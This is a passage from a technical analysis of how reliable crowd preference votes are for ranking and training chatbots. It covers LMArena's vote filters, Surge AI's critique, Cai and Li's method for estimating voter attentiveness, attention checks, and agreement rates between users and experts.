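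Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 visitors whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 apparently normal visitors with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter setting it flagged 14 people, 13 of them from the abnormal group. The researchers call this a true positive rate of about 90%, but that figure is the share of flagged visitors who were abnormal. The test missed 12 of the 25 abnormal visitors. Those it missed didn't behave abnormally all the time, which would also be true of someone who votes carefully on some days and hurriedly on others. The trial did not knowingly include people who type sensible questions and then vote without reading.

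In September 2025, LMArena added a filter aimed more directly at arbitrary votes. It removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, on the grounds that these votes aren't based on the quality of the answers. Zhao and colleagues would call such votes apathetic. In its announcement, LMArena doesn't describe the statistical test or give the number of votes removed.

Arena began applying its vote filters more consistently in January 2026 and reported minimal changes to the rankings. This is reassuring for the rankings, but it doesn't show that few voters are careless. Random votes largely cancel out in a ranking, so removing them would change little even if there were many. A filter that missed most of them would also change little. Arena's April 2026 policy no longer lists the safeguards, so outsiders have less information than they did a year earlier.

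### Surge AI's review of 500 votes

Surge AI, which sells professional annotation, argues that no amount of filtering can fix Arena's votes. It says visitors skim responses for two seconds and then reward length, formatting and emojis, even when the answer is wrong. It gives no timing data for the two-second figure, but it reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

Surge gives two examples of voters preferring answers with factual errors. In one, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The rectangular pan has an area of 117 square inches and the round one about 64, so anyone who followed the advice would have far too much batter or far too little. In the other, the winning answer placed one of Dorothy's lines from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. The voter in the cake pan example is unlikely to have had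 a private purpose that would justify the choice.

The 52% figure is much harder to interpret. In the body of its post, Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, how many people judged each one or whether the reviewers already knew how the visitor had voted. It also doesn't explain how it counted ties. If ties were excluded, visitors voting at random would disagree with the reviewers 50% of the time, so 52% would mean that Arena's voters did no better than chance. If a tie was a third option, visitors picking at random would disagree about 67% of the time, so 52% would mean that Arena's voters did noticeably better than chance.

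The choice of votes matters just as much. A reviewer who looked for votes where long, confident answers beat short, correct ones could reach 52%, but that figure would not describe the average vote. The graduate students who re-judged Arena votes for Chiang and colleagues agreed with roughly three-quarters of them, which is hard to reconcile with Surge's figure unless the two samples or standards were very different. Surge's review therefore shows that Arena voters sometimes reward plain errors, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

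Surge also has a commercial interest here, because a lab that distrusts free votes has more reason to pay for annotation. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* describes Surge as one of the companies whose public benchmarks help to sell research, data or evaluation products. Arena has the opposite interest, since it supports itself by selling evaluations based on human feedback to AI labs and other businesses, according to its *FAQ*.

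Arena had documented quality checks, so Surge is wrong to claim that it has no quality control. Surge's narrower complaint, that voters are never barred for repeatedly missing invented facts, is better supported. None of the documented checks tests whether a voter notices a false statement, as a gold question would.

LMArena argues that leaving its voters unpaid is an advantage. It says they vote out of genuine interest, can skip a vote when unsure, and include specialists whom labelling firms could not hire, judging answers to their own prompts. The argument has some merit, since annotators paid by the task earn more by hurrying, while bored volunteers can leave. But people interested in trying new models may not be interested in comparing their answers carefully, and LMArena offers no measurements of how long visitors read or how many of them are specialists.

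Arena has since conceded part of the critics' case about factual errors. When it introduced a factuality ranking in July 2026, it acknowledged that votes may not reflect factual accuracy because checking claims by hand is slow. Its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes the worry much as Surge does: people choose an answer full of errors because it is well presented.

Voting works the same way under the new ranking. Arena takes a random sample of comparisons, extracts the claims that can be checked on the web, and has AI search agents estimate the probability that each is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factual comparison. These results count for 25% of a model's combined score, and votes count for the rest. The default ranking still leaves factuality out, so users have to switch the new one on.

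In about 130,000 audited text comparisons, 87% of the claims were true. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's popularity with voters and its factual accuracy, so popularity is a poor guide to accuracy. Part of the reason for the weak correlation is that a model can avoid false claims by making very few claims, which voters dislike.

The audit changes a model's score but not the votes, so the vote for the cake-pan answer is unchanged. Arena shares conversation data with the companies whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models. A company that wanted to train on votes like this one would need to check the facts itself, and that check would still not show whether the voter had read both answers.

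## The case for using user labels after estimating who pays attention

A single vote can't show whether the voter read both answers, but a long record of votes gives some indication. People who read carefully usually prefer a strong model's answers to a weak model's, while people who click at random choose each about half the time. Cai and Li use this difference to estimate how attentive each user is, and propose training only on labels from users who seem attentive. Their proposal is based on the idea that users know best what they meant, but that a company should check their labels before trusting them.

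### A formula for attentiveness

Developers usually generate both answers with the same model. Each answer is then equally likely to be the better one, so a careful user and a random clicker would both choose the first answer about half of the time. Cai and Li instead have a stronger model, A, write one answer and a weaker model, B, write the other. These could be two versions of the same chatbot. They assume that a user's choices follow this formula:

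P(label = A) = 1/2 + η × (p − 1/2)

Here P(label = A) is the probability that the user picks A's answer, p is the share of all people who would prefer that answer for this prompt, and η (eta) is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If p is 0.9, a user with η = 1 picks A's answer 90% of the time, one with η = 0.5 picks it 70% of the time, and one with η = 0 picks it 50% of the time. A user with η = 0.5 behaves as if she judged half of the pairs carefully and tossed a coin for the rest.

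The formula also works for careless users who don't choose at random. If the chatbot randomizes which side A's answer appears on, someone who always clicks on the left still picks A half the time, and the formula correctly gives her an attentiveness of 0.

Nobody knows p for a particular prompt, but a company needs only its average over a user's prompts, μ (mu). The user picks A with an overall probability of 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2), so a company that knows μ can estimate her attentiveness, η, from how many pairs she has judged and how often she picked A. It doesn't have to read her conversations, show them to a second annotator or plant test questions in them.

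The estimate of a user's attention uses their whole record, so one unusual choice lowers it only slightly. The method would keep the label from the woman with high blood pressure who preferred the shorter answer about coffee, as long as her other choices suggested that she was paying attention.

### From a tally of choices to a probability

The simplest version of the model divides users into two groups: attentive users and casual users, who pay little attention. To sort users into these groups, the company needs to know how each group behaves and how large it is, but it can't learn this without sorting them first. The expectation-maximization algorithm, a standard statistical method, starts with a guess and improves it by alternating between two steps.

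The expectation step calculates the probability that each user belongs to each group, assuming the current guess is right. Suppose μ is 0.74, and the guess is that 20% of users are casual (η = 0.2) and 80% are attentive (η = 0.98). One user has picked the stronger model 28 times in 50.

| | If she is casual | If she is attentive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the stronger model each time | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.548 | 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.24 = 0.735 |
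| Chance of picking it exactly 28 times in 50 | 11.1% | 0.32% |
| Share of such users in the population | 20% | 80% |
| The last two rows multiplied | 2.23% | 0.26% |

The second row comes from the binomial formula, which for a casual user gives 0.548²⁸ × 0.452²² times the number of ways 28 picks can fall among 50. The probability that this user is casual is 2.23 ÷ (2.23 + 0.26), or about 0.90. A casual user is about 34 times as likely as an attentive one to produce her record, but attentive users are four times as common, so the odds that she is casual are between 8 and 9 to 1.

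The maximization step uses these probabilities to improve the guess. This user now counts as 0.90 of a casual user and 0.10 of an attentive one. The new estimate of the share of casual users is the average of everyone's probability of being casual. The new estimate of each group's attentiveness is:

(picks of A − picks of B) ÷ ((2μ − 1) × number of labels)

Each user's picks and labels count towards a group's estimate in proportion to her probability of belonging to that group. This user's data alone would give an estimate of (28 − 22) ÷ (0.48 × 50), or 0.25. If the only other user had picked A 37 times in 50, the new estimates would be 0.25 for casual users and 0.93 for attentive ones. The algorithm repeats both steps with the new numbers until the numbers stop changing.

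Algorithms of this kind can settle on a wrong answer after a bad first guess. Cai and Li prove that theirs approaches the true values as the numbers of users and labels grow, provided that all users share one known μ. In their simulations, the least accurate estimate was off by 5% with 400 users and 50 labels each, and by 0.5% with 800 users and 200 labels each. When attentiveness varied smoothly across users instead of falling into two groups, the error was 15% with the smaller sample and below 1% with the larger one.

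Finally, the company sets a threshold, η*, and keeps a user's labels only if the probability that her attentiveness is at least η* reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. With the example's numbers and a threshold between 0.2 and 0.98, a user would have to pick the stronger model at least 35 times in 50. About 77% of attentive users and only about 2% of casual ones would pass, so the remaining data would be very clean, but the company would lose the labels of nearly a quarter of its attentive users.

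### Experiments with simulated users

Cai and Li had no real users to label the data, so they simulated 400 users, who each gave 50 labels in most runs. The prompts came from two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, stood in for careful judgement. For each pair of answers, a simulated user had probability η of picking the one the reward model scored higher, and otherwise chose at random.

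The researchers then trained a language model with DPO on all of the labels and, separately, on only those from the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness. Each win rate below is the share of test prompts on which the trained model scored higher than the same model before DPO. In the "two groups" setting, 20% of users had an attentiveness of 0.2 and the rest had 0.98. In the "smooth" setting, attentiveness varied continuously around an average of 0.75.

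| Model trained | Prompts | Simulated users | Win rate, all labels | Win rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | UltraFeedback | Two groups | 63% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | UltraFeedback | Smooth | 58% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer3 | Two groups | 67% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer3 | Smooth | 67% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | Two groups | 52% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | Smooth | 51% | 52% |
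| Llama-3.1-8B | HelpSteer3 | Two groups | 58% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HelpSteer3 | Smooth | 56% | 60% |

Filtering raised the win rate in all eight comparisons, by about 4 points on average, although it removed a fifth of the users. Removing 20% worked best when the users' average attentiveness was 0.75, but removing more worked better when it was 0.5.

The size of the gap between the two answering models also affected the results. The next table uses Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback and the smooth distribution. Its last column shows the result of choosing users by their true attentiveness, which is possible only in a simulation.

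| Models that wrote the answers | μ | All labels | Filtered by estimate | Filtered by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 7B | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering did not help when the same model wrote both answers. In that case, every user picks each answer half of the time on average, so the filter discards users at random. The labels themselves were no worse, since choosing users by their true attentiveness still gave a win rate of 67%.

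A smaller gap also means that each user must supply more labels. To tell the casual users from the attentive ones in the earlier example, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, a company would need about 10 labels per user if μ were 0.98, about 70 if it were 0.74 and about 440 if it were 0.6. Comparison mode appears only occasionally, so few users would supply 440 labels.

A very large gap causes other problems. Cai and Li cite earlier work in which rejected answers that were far too weak made DPO less effective. They call 0.74 the best setting they tried, although its filtered win rate only equals that at 0.98. A company would also have to show its customers answers from a much weaker model. It could avoid this by using the pairs it already shows when testing an updated chatbot against the current one, but if the two versions are nearly equal, μ will be close to 0.5.

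The win rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same reward model simulated the attentive users, supplied the estimates of μ and judged the results. They show that the filter can recover this reward model's preferences after random clicks partly hid them, but not that people would prefer the trained chatbot. Two standard tests, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics, provide a more independent check. Filtering improved both of Qwen's scores in all four settings, by 0.4 to 2.5 points, but the results for Llama were mixed. The GSM8K scores come in steps of half a point, which suggests that the test had about 200 questions. If so, differences of 2 points in GSM8K scores could easily be due to chance.

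The simulation also makes attentive users unrealistically consistent. A user with an attentiveness of 0.98 agrees with the reward model on 99% of pairs, whereas the trained labelers for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same reward model matched only 64% of human choices in 16,000 votes from Arena.

Some of those voters were presumably careless, so suppose that careful users would agree with the reward model on 75% of pairs and that their disagreements favour neither answering model. The true μ for the Qwen and Llama pair would then be 0.62 instead of 0.74, and the company would need about 300 labels per user instead of 70. The method could still work for heavy users, but far fewer people would have given enough labels.

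### Where the estimates can go wrong

The labels alone can't separate a user's attentiveness (η) from μ, the probability that a fully attentive user picks the stronger model, because only the product of η and μ − 1/2 affects how often the user picks that model. Someone who picks it 60% of the time may be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly inattentive (η = 0.2) with μ at 1. The same is true of a whole population. If μ is 0.74, two groups with attentiveness of 0.2 and 0.98 behave the same as groups with 0.1 and 0.49 would if μ were 0.98, and no number of labels could distinguish the two cases.

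Cai and Li therefore suggest estimating μ by asking engineers or language experts to judge a few tens of sampled pairs. The company could also use prior knowledge, for example that people rarely prefer the stronger model more than 70% of the time. The algorithm can sometimes find a shared μ without such help if attentiveness varies smoothly and follows a known type of curve, but then the missing information comes from the assumption about the curve.

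A few dozen expert judgements leave a lot of uncertainty. If experts judge 50 pairs and prefer the stronger model in 74% of them, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The best-fitting attentiveness for the user with 28 picks could then be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.5.

This uncertainty matters less if the company only wants to rank its users. When everyone shares the same μ and has judged the same number of pairs, a wrong value of μ changes the estimates but not their order, so the company can discard the bottom fifth without knowing μ. In one of Cai and Li's simulations, replacing the true μ with a rough prior barely affected how well the filter found attentive users. The company still needs μ to decide whether to discard a fifth of its users or half.

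Differences between users' prompts are harder to deal with. Someone who mostly asks for unit conversions will often get a correct answer from both models. If μ is 0.55 for her prompts, she will pick the stronger model 55% of the time even if she reads every word, and a filter that assumes 0.74 will estimate her attentiveness at 0.21. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points to a similar problem: people can give a preference label when they have no underlying preference, and on such pairs a careful user's labels look like a careless user's.

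Cai and Li offer three ways to allow for differences between users' prompts:

- **Grouping users by topic.** Doctoral students in chemistry and mathematics, for example, could each have their own μ. In a simulation with 5,000 users in two groups, the algorithm moved towards the correct μ for each group. However, the researchers had told it which group each user belonged to, and many real users ask about several topics.
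- **Estimating μ for each user with a reward model.** The reward model predicts how likely each of A's answers is to win, and the company averages the predictions over the user's prompts. Averaging reduces random errors in the predictions, but if the reward model overrates long answers, the estimate of μ will have the same bias.
- **Giving each user a range of plausible values.** The range would be narrow for familiar topics and wide for unfamiliar ones. In their example the wide range runs from 0.5 to 1, which rules out prompts on which the weaker model is actually better.

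A user may also sincerely prefer the weaker model's style, perhaps because its answers are shorter. If she picks it 35 times in 50, she is almost certainly paying attention, since someone choosing by coin toss would pick it at least that often only about once in 300 tries. But the formula doesn't allow for a consistent preference for the weaker model, so it gives her the lowest possible attentiveness, and the filter removes her labels. A company could keep such users by accepting anyone whose choices differ clearly from an even split in either direction, but this would also keep people who deliberately vote for the worse answer.

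The model also assumes that each user is equally attentive all the time. Cai and Li acknowledge that people may read long answers less carefully and pay more attention when one answer is clearly right. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related concern that labels may also shift with the rater's state, while the usual methods treat disagreement as noise around a fixed preference. Cai and Li suggest estimating attentiveness for each comparison instead of each user. They haven't built such a model, which would need more information than a tally of choices because each comparison has only one label.

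Careless users can also pass the filter if their shortcut favours the stronger model. Suppose the stronger model writes the longer answer 74% of the time. Someone who always clicks on the longer answer without reading it will pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, as often as a fully attentive user would when μ is 0.74. The filter removes choices unrelated to the models' strength, but not a bias that most users share, because that bias helps determine which model counts as stronger. A company could reduce this problem by choosing pairs of answers with similar lengths, although users could still share other biases.

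Cai and Li also mention rewarding attentive users with credits or badges. This might encourage careful reading, but if the reward depended on picking the stronger model's answer, some users would try to guess which model wrote each answer.

### Methods that need several labels for the same pair

Statisticians have estimated annotators' reliability without gold questions since at least 1979, when Dawid and Skene published a method that also uses expectation-maximization. It needs several people to label the same items. The method alternates between estimating the right answer to each item, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and estimating each annotator's reliability from how often they match those answers.

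When annotators choose between two equally likely answers, one who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The more reliable annotator therefore outweighs five of the less reliable ones when all five disagree with her, whereas a simple majority vote would favor the five.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies a similar method to preference labels. The method estimates how often each annotator gives each possible label when the first answer is truly better, when the second is better and when they are tied. An annotator's reliability score is the average of their rates of correct labels in these three cases. For example, someone who is right 90% of the time in the first case, 85% in the second and 50% in the third scores 0.75. The method then removes pairs it estimates to be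 ties, because preference training needs a winner in each pair.

Neither method can estimate a user's reliability from that user's labels alone. If only one person has judged each pair, her labels never conflict with anyone else's, and the data fit equally well whether she is always right or guessing. Both methods therefore need a standard of comparison, which Dawid and Skene get from other annotators and Cai and Li get from the known difference between two unequal models.

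The overlapping labels help identify the better answer in each pair, whereas Cai and Li's method estimates only how far to trust a user. But overlapping labels also bring back the problem of hidden intent, because a method that uses them would count the woman's choice of the shorter coffee answer against her reliability.

*RE-PO* (2025) compares each annotator's labels with the preferences that the model being trained on them has learned so far. If an annotator's labels keep conflicting with those preferences, the method gives them less weight instead of discarding them, which wastes less data. In MultiPref, a dataset with 227 annotators, the method found a large reliable group and a smaller group whose labels it gave less weight. The smaller group remained even when the researchers started by assuming that 99% of labels were reliable. The method can be misled, though, because an annotator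 can disagree with the model either because she is careless or because the model is wrong.

### Attention checks

A more direct way to find careless voters is to include some comparisons with an obvious winner. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a site where visitors to a language-modelling conference, and others online, compared chatbots that AI agents had trained. Some comparisons paired an ordinary answer with an off-topic one. Voters passed 100 of 102 such checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second.

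Someone choosing randomly between the two answers would fail half of the checks, so the results fit a random voting rate of about 4% in the first round and 7% in the second. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few failures. The voters were also probably more interested in comparing chatbots than ordinary users are.

People can pass a check without reading much, because an off-topic answer is obvious at a glance. The researchers also rejected votes cast too quickly for anyone to have read both answers, and all votes from browsers that mostly failed this speed test. These and other filters removed 394 of 1,685 ordinary votes (23%) in the first round and 125 of 1,444 (9%) in the second. If most of the rejected votes were too fast, many people who could spot an off-topic answer were not reading closely enough to compare two plausible ones.

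An attention check is similar to Cai and Li's method with μ close to 1, so a few checks reveal a lot about whether a user is paying attention. A user with an attentiveness of 0.98 has about a 95% chance of passing five in a row, while one with 0.2 has about an 8% chance. But the checks provide almost no useful training data, because any current model can already tell a relevant answer from an off-topic one. In a chatbot, they would also waste one of the two answers a customer had asked for. Cai and Li's comparisons can both measure attention and provide useful training data if the weaker model is still reasonably good.

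Attention checks don't remove shared biases either, and voters who pass them can still favour an answer just for its length. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive first-round votes that passed the filters and compared answers of different lengths. Huang and colleagues found that this share was 57% when the lengths were similar and 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Some of the longer answers may have been better, so this preference may not all be error.

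### Curation by people and AI together

Another approach is to correct the labels without estimating who is careful. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and selected 26 million for training reward models. They combined a little careful human work with a lot of automatic checking.

In the first stage, fewer than 20 trained annotators verified a sample of pairs. They followed detailed instructions, used search engines to check facts and had AI models run code to test whether it worked, but they had to make the final decision themselves. Language models labelled further pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples.

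The team trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. For each pair the model got wrong, the team retrieved up to eight similar pairs for labelling. It also retrieved some similar pairs for those the model got right with little confidence. After eight rounds, the team had collected roughly a million pairs.

The second stage needed no further human labels. If the reward model's preference matched a pair's original label, the team could keep the pair without further checking. If not, the team used language models to choose the better answer, again guided by human-verified examples. The team also trained a separate reward model on human-verified labels alone as another check on the original labels.

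A smaller experiment tested how much each kind of checking contributed. Adding pairs that only language models had checked raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while adding pairs that people had checked raised it by 2.3. Another experiment compared different ways of working for the human annotators:

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
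| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI tools and the full instructions | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The annotators in the first row saw roughly what a user in comparison mode sees, and their labels helped very little. This suggests that attention is not enough for difficult questions. An attentive user who doesn't check the facts may still choose the wrong answer, and Cai and Li's filter would keep her label. User labels might not be as weak as these annotators' labels, though, because a user knows her own purpose and the annotators didn't.

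Liu and colleagues also measured how often different kinds of labelling matched the human-verified labels. On objective questions, language models alone matched 75%, people without AI tools matched 81%, and language models guided by people and by similar verified examples matched 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. This comparison is biased towards the combined method, because the annotators had used AI tools to produce the verified labels.

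The human work was fairly cheap. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months. A company could afford to check a sample of user labels this way if its users allowed strangers to read their conversations.

The approach would still need testing on ordinary user labels. More than 99% of the original pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models. The annotators also focused on objective, uncontroversial questions and discarded pairs when they couldn't decide. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that following set guidelines for each pair may leave out minority preferences.

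This limitation matters most for labels that depend on a user's private circumstances. If the woman with high blood pressure preferred the shorter coffee answer and the reward model preferred the longer one, the second stage would send the pair to a language model. With no information about her health, the language model would probably choose the longer answer and reverse her label.

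## How often users' votes agree with expert judgement

Cai and Li simulated their users, so their experiments can't show how accurate real users are. Several teams have tested this by sampling real votes and asking experts to compare the same answers without seeing how the users voted.

Chiang and colleagues had experts recheck two sets of Arena votes. Both sets compared GPT-4-Turbo, then among the strongest models, with another model. This was Llama-2-13B, a much weaker model, in one set and GPT-3.5-Turbo in the other. In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) rechecked votes on prompts that included an image, and Miroyan and colleagues rechecked votes on chatbots that search the web. In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied a site where visitors can run the code that the models write. Their experts had to run every program and decide within ten minutes.

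*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a looser method on a site that answers questions about scientific literature. Three of its authors reviewed 150 public votes. They skipped 17 because they didn't know the subject, and rated the rest as clearly reasonable (74%), debatable (17%) or wrong (9%). Because they were rating the votes rather than the answers, they evidently knew how each person had voted, which makes a choice easier to accept. If they had judged the answers blind and agreed with half of the debatable votes, they would have agreed with about 82% of the votes they rated.

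| Votes | Number rechecked | Judges | Ties | Users with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | Apparently 160 | Two graduate students | Not stated | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| Arena, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5 | Apparently 160 | Two graduate students | Not stated | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |
| VisionArena | 100 | Three PhD students | Left out | 72% | 77% |
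| VisionArena | 100 | Three PhD students | Counted | 56% | 59% |
| BigCodeArena | 470 | Two programmers with over five years' experience | Not stated | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |
| Search Arena | 100 | Three experts | Left out | 68% | Not reported |
| SciArena | 133 | Three of the authors | Not relevant | 9% of votes judged wrong | Not reported for these votes |

Users agreed with experts somewhat less often than experts agreed with one another, but the gap is small in most rows. In the GPT-3.5 comparisons, the second expert agreed with the users more often than with the other expert, as did one of the two BigCodeArena experts. The samples are small, though. With 160 votes, a 75% agreement rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

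The BigCodeArena votes are also not typical user labels. Fifteen recruited volunteers with detailed guidelines supplied some of them. Zhuo and colleagues kept only conversations with at least two exchanges in which the code had run, about a third of the total. Their result suggests that people judge code well once they have seen what it does, but users of a comparison mode often can't see that before they choose.

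### Chance, ties and easy comparisons

Two people who toss coins between two answers will agree half of the time, so an agreement rate of 72% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, VisionArena's 72% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.44, and the experts' 77% to 0.54. For BigCodeArena, Zhuo and colleagues report kappas of 0.61 and 0.72 between the original voters and the experts, and 0.67 between the experts. These figures imply chance agreement of about 50%, as two equally popular options would give, so the researchers probably excluded ties or had very few.

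Chance agreement rises when judges favour one option. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people judged whether AI agents had complied with a written policy. After they settled on a clearer criterion, their agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa stayed at 0.31 because both had started to answer "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement from about 50% to 63%. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators gave the same answer to one question for all 400 items. Chance agreement was therefore also 100%, and kappa was undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. Such data can't show whether the annotators would agree on items that called for a different answer.

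On Arena, the two experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 89% and 87% of comparisons, and users preferred it in 81%. If they had all kept to these rates but chosen at random when to prefer Llama, users would have agreed with the experts about 75% and 73% of the time, and the experts with each other about 79%. The actual figures were 72.8% and 77.8% for users with the experts, and 89.8% for the experts with each other. The experts therefore agreed fairly well about which of Llama's answers were better, while users and experts hardly agreed on this at all. Users did better in the GPT-3.5 comparisons, where they agreed with the experts 7 and 12 percentage points more often than they would have by chance. The calculation is rough because it isn't clear how the researchers counted ties.

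Disagreements between users and experts matter much less for ranking models than for training them. Chou and colleagues ranked the VisionArena models using 516 expert labels, and the result correlated at 0.87 with the users' ranking. But a company that trains on labels usually already knows which of its models is stronger, and needs the labels to determine which answer is better for a particular prompt.

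Leaving out ties also raises agreement. In Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged answers to carefully written questions. They agreed with each other 63% of the time when ties were counted and 81% when they were left out. Part of the rise comes from chance agreement, which increases from 33% with three options to 50% with two. But kappa, which corrects for chance, also rises, from about 0.45 to 0.62, because dropping ties removed a third of the comparisons, including many of the hardest.

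Excluding ties had an even larger effect in *BrowserArena* (2025), where people recruited through Prolific compared AI agents that carry out tasks on websites. The majority choice of a new group of annotators matched the original label for 63% of tasks with ties included and 100% with ties excluded. A chatbot's comparison feature may not offer a tie button, so a user with no preference has to skip the question or pick an answer anyway. The figures without ties therefore probably overstate how often an expert would agree with labels from such a feature.

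Agreement is also higher when comparisons are easy. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, as a judge, agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were very unequal. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems can rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, an AI judge matched 72% of people's clear preferences, but only 47% on the pairs it scored as nearly equal.

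Agreement also depends on the type of task. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), people judged animations in which moving dots should look like a moving body. Any viewer can see whether such an animation works, and the two experts agreed with each other about 95% of the time. Users agreed with them 84% to 89% of the time. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), researchers comparing AI-written research ideas agreed with each other on overall quality only 57% of the time. A user who agreed with an expert 57% of the time would therefore be doing as well as another expert on the research ideas, but far worse than one on the animations.

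### From agreement to accuracy

An agreement rate alone doesn't show how often users are right, because some of the disagreements are the expert's mistakes. With two simplifying assumptions, it is possible to separate the two. Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that a user picks it with probability u and an expert with probability e, and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate g is:

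g = ue + (1 − u)(1 − e)

Rearranging gives a simpler form:

(2u − 1)(2e − 1) = 2g − 1

If two experts are equally accurate, we can calculate their accuracy, e, from the rate at which they agree, g, because (2e − 1)² = 2g − 1. In the Llama comparisons, the experts agreed 89.8% of the time, so 2g − 1 is 0.796. Its square root is 0.892, which makes e about 0.95. Users agreed with the two experts 75.3% of the time on average, so 2g − 1 for users and experts is 0.506. Dividing this by 0.892 gives 2u − 1 = 0.567, so the users' accuracy, u, is about 0.78.

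| Votes | Estimated accuracy of users | Estimated accuracy of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Arena, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| VisionArena, without ties | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BigCodeArena | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In every row, users' estimated accuracy is higher than their raw agreement with experts. In Search Arena, users agreed with experts on 68% of votes, but Miroyan and colleagues don't report how often the experts agreed with one another, so the size of the correction is uncertain. If the experts were always right, users were right 68% of the time. If the experts were as accurate as VisionArena's, users were right about 74% of the time, and if the experts were right 80% of the time, users were also right 80% of the time.

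Arena's users appear less accurate in the Llama comparisons, which is odd because those should have been easier. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between users and experts to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, but this doesn't explain why the gap was so much wider for Llama than for GPT-3.5. The difference might be due to chance, since each estimate of u is uncertain by at least 7 points either way.

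An average also hides differences between users. A value of 0.78 could mean that every user is right 78% of the time, or that 56% of users are always right and the rest choose at random between two responses. Filtering for attentive users would work very well in the second case but wouldn't help if all users were equally accurate.

The assumption that every pair has one right answer is clearly false for some prompts. Chiang and colleagues say that most of the disagreement between their experts came from prompts without a definite answer, where either choice was defensible. The formula counts such differences of taste as mistakes. Suppose that 20% of prompts are matters of taste and that experts are always right about the rest. They would agree on all the other 80% and on half of the 20%, or 90% in total, which is almost exactly the rate in the Llama comparisons. The formula would give them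 an accuracy of 0.95, although they had made no mistakes.

### Agreement among hired annotators

Hired annotators also make errors, and their estimated accuracy overlaps with the estimates for users, which range from 0.78 to 0.91. The same formula gives an accuracy of about 0.84 and 0.87 for the two groups of InstructGPT labelers, who agreed among themselves about 73% and 77% of the time. It gives about 0.89 for the judges in Zheng and colleagues' study, who agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded.

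Researchers with specialist knowledge don't always agree either. SciArena's first voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. When a second researcher from a closely related field judged the same answers, the two agreed 82% of the time on average, ranging from 78% in the humanities and social sciences to 87% in healthcare.

These groups judged different prompts and models, so comparing them can't establish that users are as accurate as professionals. Arena's figures come from pairs in which one model was clearly stronger, and hired annotators have a harder job when they compare closely matched answers. Still, these results don't suggest a large difference in accuracy between an average user's vote and a single professional label.

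Companies that build professional datasets can also pay several people to judge each pair of responses, which is a reason to trust a finished professional dataset more than raw user votes even if the individual judges are equally good.

### Why Surge's figure is so different

Surge AI disagreed with 52% of the Arena votes it reviewed, far more than the experts did in most of these studies.

Ties could account for much of the difference if Surge counted them as disagreements. When Chou and colleagues counted ties, experts disagreed with 44% of VisionArena's votes. Surge's figure is only 8 points higher, a gap that could be due to chance, given that one sample had 100 votes and the other had 500.

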